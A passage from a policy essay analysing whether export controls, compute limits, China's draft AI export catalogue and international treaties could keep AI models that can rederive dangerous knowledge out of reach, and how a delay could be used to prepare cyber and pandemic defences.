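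FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that smuggled chips are poorly suited to large training runs because they arrive in small, irregular batches with large markups and no warranties. This is plausible for the largest runs, which need many matching chips to work together for weeks. The argument is much weaker for a run that needs 2,000 chips, because a single batch might be enough.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, suspecting it had helped Chinese buyers get restricted technology. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month after officials asked for its sales records (Business Standard's *Explained*).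 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 prosecutors had not charged it.

The case became a political scandal in October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so they now need a licence to buy American technology and will usually be refused one. A former official argued that the listing left out a provision covering chips made abroad, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips.

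Whatever the investigation finds, it has been slow. About two years passed between its start and the listing. Open-weight models have recently needed only three to seven months to match closed ones on broad tests. Enforcement after two years may still punish a smuggler and deter others, but by then a developer could have trained several models on the chips.

The scandal gave momentum to three bills that Congress had been considering for months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or another way to monitor stocks. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual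 defence bill, according to Eastland, but the defence bill had not yet passed.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than Epoch's middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. A control that relies on a few suppliers also relies on continued support from the governments that supervise them.

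### What export controls don't reach

China also makes its own chips, but still few good ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips have less reliable software, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

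A three-year disadvantage is serious for a company that wants to build the world's best model, but it matters less to one that wants to reach a fixed level of capability. Out of every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, 4% would be 400,000, more than twice what the example run needs today. A government that controls its own chip factories can also refuse to register the chips they make.

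Chips already sold are another problem. Shavit noted in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of them, that many lacked the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to find some. He expected these chips to matter less as faster ones appeared. That is true at the frontier, where each old chip supplies an ever smaller share of the computing power a developer needs. But reaching a fixed capability takes fewer old chips each year, so for that purpose they matter more over time, for as long as they work.

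A developer could also divide its training among many data centres. Each site would use less power and attract less attention, although the sites would have to exchange information over slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that anyone breaking an agreement would try this. The November rule accounts for it by adding up the computing power of data centres that work together. Shavit's inspectors would have an advantage here too, because they sample chips regardless of location. But they can sample only registered chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine checks that focus on AI chips.

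Compute limits are weakest against a model that already exists. Anyone with a copy of the weights may need only a few dozen chips to run it. Shavit warned that people could secretly copy a trained model's weights and run it on consumer hardware, but he left this problem outside his scheme. US law has moved away from controlling weights. The November rule formally removed an export category for model weights that the previous administration had created and nobody had enforced.

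Limits on chips can still reduce how much people do with a copied model. Someone with 50 chips can ask far fewer questions and make far fewer attempts at a hard problem than someone with 50,000. This could matter for a model slightly below the rederivation threshold, which might need many attempts or very long reasoning. The limits would not protect a result that a more capable model finds on its first attempt.

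### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

There is good evidence that export controls have reduced China's computing power. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies have also been willing to pay smugglers or rent chips abroad, which suggests that they could not get enough at home. But the 9% excludes the chips they rented, so it understates the computing power they could use.

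It is harder to show how much the shortage slowed them. FDD says that Chinese founders have named export controls as their main obstacle, ahead of a lack of money or engineers. Founders are well placed to know, but those whose companies are behind have a reason to blame a lack of chips. FDD also argues that DeepSeek's leading models relied on chips bought before the controls or rented abroad, so their success doesn't show that the controls failed.

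Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the opposite view of the DeepSeek case. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but says they did not stop DeepSeek from building a high-performing model cheaply, because better algorithms and training data made up for weaker hardware. The two accounts are compatible, since controls can slow a developer while also encouraging it to find methods that need fewer chips. When the developer publishes those methods, others can use them too.

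Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Leading Chinese models are months behind American ones on most tests, and a shortage of chips probably accounts for some of that. But Chinese companies, with perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power, have still published models that match closed ones from the same year. The controls have therefore delayed a rival that wants to lead much more than one that is content to reach last year's level.

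### Slowing the frontier and holding back a fixed ability

Compute limits can help a government slow down or supervise the most capable models. The next frontier model usually needs more chips than the last, so inspectors would have only a few sites to watch, and a developer could not easily hide a training run of that size or complete it with smuggled chips. Developers might one day get better results from new ideas than from more compute, or learn to train across thousands of small sites, which would make the limits much less effective.

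Limiting computing power is most useful before any model can work out the dangerous knowledge again. If only a frontier model could do so, delaying the next frontier training run would delay the danger everywhere, including in countries that would never agree to restrict a model. Governments could use that time to protect the first such model against theft and distillation.

After the first model has crossed the threshold, compute limits can still delay later ones. Suppose that governments could reliably prevent anyone from secretly using more than 2,000 H100s for 90 days. In the example, that limit would keep the ability out of reach for about four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about two and a half years if it fell sixfold. That delay may be well worth having. But to extend it to a decade, even at the slower rate, governments would have to detect a run that used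 only three H100s.

The compute needed to train a model with a given capability can't keep falling forever, but Sastry and colleagues say it is unclear how long the fall will last. If some dangerous result could never be worked out with fewer than 10,000 chips, a permanent limit on compute might be practical. Nobody knows of such a minimum for any particular result, and a government that relied on one would learn it was wrong only when someone trained the model with fewer chips. If there is no minimum, enforcement would eventually have to extend to personal computers, which Shavit considered "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

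## Whether every government would join a restriction

Limits on chips work only where a government enforces them, and a government with its own chip factories can exempt itself. A restriction that covers every country therefore depends on what governments will agree to and whether they comply.

### What each state would have to do

Any state where someone could train a model capable enough to work out the dangerous knowledge again would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of such models and make them protect the weights from theft. It would also have to know who on its territory has enough chips to train one, and restrict its own army and intelligence services, because a model they can use for any purpose is unrestricted for them. Other states would have little reason to take its word for any of this, so it would have to let outsiders check.

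An agreement would not need every state to join at first. Most countries could not carry out a training run that takes 160,000 H100s, but 2,000 might be enough in four years, and many more governments and companies could afford that many. Members would have to keep recruiting others for the agreement to remain as effective as it was at the start.

The members would also have to define which models they were restricting. There is no public test for whether a model can work out a particular secret, and publishing one could give weaker models a useful hint. Lawmakers therefore use substitutes, such as the compute used to train a model, its size or its rank.

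### China's draft export catalogue

All three substitutes appear in a draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and 23 of them concern AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of these tests:

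- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure at the time of export.

In the draft, training on "important data" (data whose leak could harm national security or the economy) is a separate item from the size test, and the three tests are alternatives, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes the size test as applying to models trained on such data.

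ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) works out which models the tests would catch. In October, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest was at about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking test could catch many more, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a top-ten place for a single skill, for safety or even for amount of use might count.

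None of the tests tracks the rederivation threshold closely. A developer can design a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and better algorithms will allow increasingly capable models to be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The ranking test is what Toner calls a frontier target. A model no longer meets it once ten others have passed it, although the model can still work out everything it could before. In answers to reporters, the commerce ministry also promised to take technologies off the export list when they are no longer advanced (reprinted by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a dangerous ability remains just as dangerous when it is no longer advanced.

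The draft also distinguishes between ways of reaching users abroad. The table draws on the ministry's answers and a summary by the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| How a covered model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's website, app or programming interface | No licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
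| The weights are already public | No licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Licence, granted almost automatically |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign company runs the model on its own servers | Licence |

Under China's proposed export controls, a developer that gave its weights to one foreign company would need an ordinary licence, while one that gave them to the whole world could expect approval as soon as it filed. Containment would call for nearly the opposite. Officials would at least learn of a release in advance from the filing, and they could make approval less automatic later. An analyst cited in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) said it was unclear what the quick procedure would mean in practice.

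The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. The draft bans some other exports outright, including AI technology that generates malicious code, alters it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. It also bans the export of a set of methods for giving dangerous microbes new abilities. These are much closer to the knowledge that containment is meant to control. But the ban covers only exports, so it wouldn't stop anyone in China from using the same methods.

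The ministry's stated reasons are a hopeful sign for a wider agreement. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that non-state actors who acquired such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity". In ChinaTalk's view, the item on leading models has more to do with protecting intellectual property. Both motives can be real, but once a model is a year old and rivals no longer want to copy it, only the safety motive is a reason to keep restricting it.

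The public consultation ended on 15 November. A later commentary in the state-run Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), still described the controls as proposed. Only a duty to register exports in advance has taken effect, and registration is not a licence. According to a state broadcaster's account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement.

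Some developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody can download. Even so, a draft export ban with no legal force seems to have changed what Chinese companies publish, after a year of American complaints had no obvious effect.

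### American policy on Chinese models

The United States restricts chip exports to China much more than it restricts the use of Chinese models at home. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distillation. Officials have since discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

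The government has gone further in its own offices. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools built on its open-source code. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the department argued that DeepSeek might send sensitive data to servers in China. That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own service, but it applies much less to downloaded weights on an agency's own machines. It is also unrelated to what the model could help someone build.

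A day earlier, the State Department had announced sanctions over the documents that Linwei Ding stole from Google. They targeted a Chinese start-up and a venture firm said to have financed it (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026)). The venture firm denies investing in it. Neither measure penalised anyone for publishing model weights.

Americans can download Chinese models, and many do. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. A US ban would reduce the business that Chinese developers gain by publishing their models. It would do little to stop a terrorist, who could download the same file from a server in another country.

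American companies publish model weights too, and some of them defend the practice. Shivam describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July with partners including Microsoft and IBM. The alliance argues that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people run their own models. The American government has so far asked neither China nor these companies to stop publishing strong models, and if it asked China, it would have to ask the companies too.

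### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in late September to hold talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that they agreed AI should stay under human control.

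By 11 November, the US and China had launched their AI dialogue, but the channel was still being set up. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would help, because two governments can't restrict the same models until they agree on how to identify them. But nothing announced so far limits what either country may train or publish.

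Even the incident channel would require further steps from both governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

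### A plan to keep dangerous models from terrorists

Two published proposals go much further than current policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI), proposes treating powerful AI much as states have treated materials for weapons of mass destruction. Its nonproliferation plan is meant to keep catastrophic abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but it leaves the great powers free to have their own advanced models.

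Under the plan, governments would first license sales of advanced chips, record where each one is, and check that it stays there. The chips could also carry firmware (built-in software that controls hardware) to confirm their location and disable them if someone moves them without permission.

Developers would then secure their weights against theft, including theft by employees. The third part of the plan is to build safeguards into the models and the services around them, so that the public can't get help with a biological weapon while vetted researchers can still use the models for sensitive work. Publishing the weights of a model with such abilities would defeat both measures, so the plan depends on governments preventing publication.

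Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rival governments can cooperate on a restriction because none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons even while each had thousands of them aimed at the other. The plan therefore requires much less trust than a general halt to AI development would.

This arrangement also achieves less, because each great power would keep models that its own officials could use without outside limits. Under the strict definition, that would not be a universal restriction. Containment would then depend on every one of those governments guarding its model weights and the answers it obtained. To manage rivalry between the powers, the strategy relies on deterrence. A state that tried to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect others to sabotage its project, by cyberattack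 or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. That threat might discourage an attempt to dominate, but it is a poor way to stop a ministry from quietly running a model a little above the threshold, because rivals may not notice and probably wouldn't risk a war over it.

### A plan to stop stronger models altogether

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would forbid anyone from training a dangerous model, which avoids the question of who may hold one. They wrote it to prevent superintelligence, which they fear people could not control, but its rules would also hold back models that might work out dangerous results.

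A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. The ban is far stricter than any current law. Its limit is a hundredth of the compute threshold in China's draft, and about a sixth of the compute Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

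Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who secretly linked 20 permitted clusters could do it in 90 days. Small clusters are a bigger worry for specialised models, because 16 chips could supply all the computation that went into the protein model AlphaFold 2 in six months.

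A limit on compute alone would weaken each year as training became more efficient. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling after 5.7 years if the compute it needed fell threefold a year, or after 3.5 years if it fell sixfold. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient or help people evade the monitoring. If this slowed the yearly fall to 1.5-fold, the ceiling would hold for about 15 years. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, because one person can do some of it with a notebook and a small computer. Enforcement would rely on legal bans, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work.

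Under the treaty, members would also deny chips to countries that refuse to join, and could impose sanctions on them. If a country appeared to be building a forbidden model anyway, members could sabotage the project and, as a last resort, use force. These measures directly address the weakest-link problem, but they would require governments to risk war based on intelligence about what a data center was being used for.

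MIRI's researchers believe their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Containing knowledge depends as much on when governments act as on whether they are willing to. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of Kimi K3. If a current open-weight model can already work out a given result, or could with longer reasoning and better tools, a ban on stronger models would come too late to contain that result.

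### Why governments might agree

A government can benefit from restricting dangerous models whatever its rivals do, and this is the best reason for hope. Hackers might turn a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals, for example, so China has a reason to restrict its models even without an American promise to do the same. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot made their changes without any treaty, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Where the danger comes mainly from criminals and terrorists, the two countries are closer to the coordination game than to the prisoner's dilemma, and talks and shared tests could help by reassuring each side about the other.

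There are also few parties to persuade at present. A handful of companies in two countries train the most capable models, and they rely on a chip supply chain that runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. If the United States and China agreed to a restriction, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments cooperated, no outsider could soon get enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without help from someone inside the agreement.

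That advantage applies only to models near the frontier. Countries that were never consulted could work out any result that takes a much smaller model, and the first two powers would eventually face this situation with every result.

### Why some would refuse or cheat

China has benefited from publishing weights. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, recognition and users around the world, at some cost in revenue, and a leading open model also brings prestige. Under a restriction, China would give up more than its American rivals, who mostly sell access to closed models already, so it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as chips, which it wants most.

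The United States has been moving the other way. The day after the November rule on renting chips, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). An American official would see the rule as a way to keep dangerous computing power from a rival. If the United States also asked China to stop publishing its best models, Beijing would see the two measures together as asking China to accept permanent second place. The talks could fail even if both sides were sincere.

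Other governments are mistrustful too. When the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, every other country saw that it could lose access to American models. China's draft now creates the same risk for Chinese ones. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, said the world was becoming more fragmented in its access to technology. A government that can't rely on either supplier has a good reason to pay for a model of its own. Restrictions by a few powers can therefore increase the number of developers that a later agreement would have to include.

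This would matter less if the suppliers guaranteed access for harmless purposes. China's ministry has offered easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it promotes. But a guarantee that a state can withdraw is about as reliable as relations with that state, and many governments would still want to hold the weights themselves.

Secret programmes are the hardest problem. Armies and intelligence services want the abilities that make an unrestricted model dangerous, so states deciding whether to join a restriction often face something like a prisoner's dilemma. A state can hide chips made in its own factories, classify the work and punish anyone who talks. Inspectors could probably find a secret training run that needed 160,000 chips, but they would have very little chance of catching a government that only had to run a stolen or downloaded model on a few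 dozen.

### What the weapons treaties achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the most successful agreement of this kind. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any and accepted inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six weapons, then dismantled them before joining in 1991.

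The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons, since American allies had other protection and bombs are expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

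Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than one in twenty members of the United Nations, which is a very good result for arms control. A universal restriction on AI models with the same record would fail, because nine countries would still have unrestricted models and one is enough to work out the dangerous knowledge again. The harm would depend on what those countries did next. Most nuclear states have guarded their designs, but the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received plans for a bomb. If he had been selling a file that ran on ordinary computers, his customers would not have needed years of work on centrifuges, and they could have passed the file on at no cost.

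The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons for everyone but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, nevertheless expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but few details until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the attempt collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

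The equipment involved helps explain why the results differed. Enriching uranium takes a large, specialised plant with few other uses, while a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look much the same. Frontier AI training is now closer to the nuclear case because it needs large sites and scarce parts from a few suppliers. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, training a model with that ability becomes more like the biological case. Governments that want inspections would do better to agree on them while training still needs large sites.

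Despite its size, the Soviet programme is not known to have given a weapon to a terrorist group, even after the Soviet Union collapsed and the programme's scientists went unpaid. Western governments were worried enough to fund civilian research for some of them. A state that cheats on a restriction may still keep what it learns secret for a long time, because it wants an advantage and doesn't want the weapon used at home. Cheating by a government is therefore less immediately dangerous than publication by a company, although both count as failures under the strict definition of a universal restriction.

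### Surveillance and concentrated power

Enforcing a restriction could require intrusive surveillance even if every government agreed to it. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes what might be necessary if a technology let any small group destroy a city. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officials would review what it flagged and send someone to intervene. Bostrom did not recommend this system, but used it to show how far prevention might have to go in the worst case. He warned that it could make tyranny easier even if its builders meant well.

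Restricting AI models would at first take far less surveillance than Bostrom describes, because inspectors could watch data centres and leave homes alone. It would take more as dangerous models became small enough to run on personal computers. Software that could recognise a forbidden model could probably also recognise the letters, medical records and political opinions that people keep on the same machines. Limits on research raise a similar difficulty. Under the "born classified" rule, the American government could give three physicists security clearances and have them work at a secure site. A treaty that applied the rule to algorithms would affect many thousands of people, most of whom have never had anything to do with weapons.

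Restrictions also give power to whoever keeps the restricted models. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it divides the world into states that may have the bomb and states that may not. Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, governments left out of the leading group could make the same objection, and they would be giving up more, since AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a country's hospitals and exports. MIRI's ban would also apply to the United States and China, but it would leave them with the best existing models and most of the chips.

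An international body could hold the strongest models and share their benefits, but its members would have to decide who controlled it, and a thief or a faction would need to target only one institution. Outside audits, courts and rules on access could limit abuse of the power these models give inside a country that already respects such safeguards. They are much weaker between countries, because no court can make a great power hand over its model weights.

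The two drawbacks also reinforce each other. Nobody could employ enough people to read the records of every computer that might run a dangerous model, so governments would use AI, and the restricted models would be the most capable of doing this. The few states allowed to keep those models would then also be best able to watch everybody else.

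## What an incomplete restriction can still achieve

Governments are unlikely to restrict every model that could work out a dangerous result. But a restriction that eventually fails may still keep a weapon out of people's hands for a year, and defenders can do a lot of work in that time.

### Time, people and cost

A partial restriction can delay access to a dangerous ability, limit how many people have it, and make each attempt to use it harder. It can't keep a result secret once somebody has published it, but it can reduce the harm people do with it.

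Suppose defences against a kind of attack take D months to build, and the work starts when the first restricted model shows that the attack is possible. An unrestricted model with the same ability appears L months later, so people are exposed for D − L months. If attackers succeed r times a month on average during that time, the expected number of successes is r(D − L), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−r(D − L)).

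The table uses invented numbers. Defences take 24 months, and without any restriction attackers would succeed once a year on average.

| Restriction | Months exposed | Successes a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 | 2 | 86% |
| Six months' delay | 18 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Delay, and half as many people with access | 18 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Delay, half the people, and costs that deter half of them | 18 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |

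Delay achieves little by itself here because the defences take much longer. If the defences took only eight months, the same delay would cut the chance of a successful attack from 49% to 15%.

The delay helps only if people use it to prepare a defence. If nobody starts work on one until the unrestricted model appears, people are still exposed for 24 months, only later. If no defence is possible, the restriction postpones the harm without making it less likely in the end.

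Restrictions mostly stop limiting how many people have access to dangerous knowledge once someone publishes the weights of a capable model. They can make attacks harder for longer than that, because an attacker may also need materials, equipment and skill that no model can supply.

### What to do with the delay

L is what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers keep their most capable models private for longer and that researchers get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that defensive work starts before any model has them. When OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, she thought the buffer for that ability had already begun.

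Toner's examples of useful work include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. She also accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

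*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic way to look for defences. It describes a chain in which a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that the ability will spread and finding ways to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects.

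In one example, a criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell its documents to a foreign state, which could then copy a weapon. He uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees.

- To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find. The threat of prosecution may also put the criminal off.
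- To defend against emails that arrive anyway, it can train staff to spot them, install software that warns about them, and let only a few people open sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
- To remedy a successful theft, it can have false documents on its servers so that the buyer is misled. The government can make it less attractive for people who know how the weapon works to take jobs with the foreign state, since the documents may be of little use without them.

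These measures work equally well whichever model wrote the emails. They also require the company and the government to act at several points, so one failure needn't be a disaster. But they take time to organise. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

### Whether defences can be ready in time

Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Developers can repair a single software flaw well within that time. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a repair is available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair.

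The difficulty is the number of flaws. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, and the scan had turned up 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had passed on 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days.

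By November, only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record (0.6%) were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Anthropic had said in May that the bottleneck was how quickly people could check flaws, report them, and write and distribute repairs.

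The backlog is probably smaller than these figures suggest. About 1,650 findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic also says it may miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Even so, the upper end of the recent lag is seven months, and most of the work on these flaws remained.

Companies that own their code have been much faster at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were faster largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

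A software fix protects users only after they install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux that its developers fixed in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, were still preparing their own updates, while a security researcher was seeing scans that appeared to look for vulnerable machines. Many businesses also run old versions of software. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that when IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in common Java libraries, they had to rewrite the fixes for the older versions their customers used.

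Power and water companies take longer to update their equipment, because it may run for decades and they often have to shut it down to update it. Within a few months, they are more likely to manage temporary protections, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet or practising how to restart a power grid.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. That target is shorter than a four-month lag, but the COVID-19 vaccines took much longer. About 11 months (326 days) passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and Britain's authorisation of the first vaccine to complete a large trial.

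But the adaptation buffer starts when a restricted model first has a dangerous ability, whereas the 100 days start when scientists recognise a particular disease. Knowing that a model could help someone make a new pathogen doesn't let vaccine developers work out which one to prepare for. The 100 days would therefore usually start after an attack, however long the buffer had been.

If 100 people had the disease when scientists recognised it and the total doubled every week, about 2 million people would have caught it by the time the vaccine was ready 100 days later. If masks and other precautions slowed the doubling to every three weeks, the total would be about 2,700. Distributing a vaccine takes longer still. A year after Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, slightly more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but only about 6% of people in low-income countries had.

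The buffer is still useful for general preparation, such as stockpiling masks, improving disease monitoring and arranging vaccine trials in advance. The table gives approximate times for several defences.

| Hazard | Main defence | Time needed | Ready in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a company's own online service | The company repairs its code | Days to weeks | Usually |
| Flaws in shared open-source software | Maintainers repair it and users update | Weeks for one flaw, far longer for thousands | Partly |
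| Flaws in power or water equipment | Operators update or replace it | Months to decades | Rarely |
| A known pathogen with a proven vaccine | Governments stockpile and distribute doses | Months to years | Only if stocks already exist |
| A new contagious pathogen | Scientists develop a vaccine | At least 100 days after recognition, plus distribution | No |

The average lag between closed and open-weight models can also overstate or understate how long defenders have to prepare for a particular ability. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had clearly matched it on every hacking test, so defenders had more time to prepare for its hardest attacks than the average implied. They would have less time for an ability that open-weight models reached almost as soon as closed ones.

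### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

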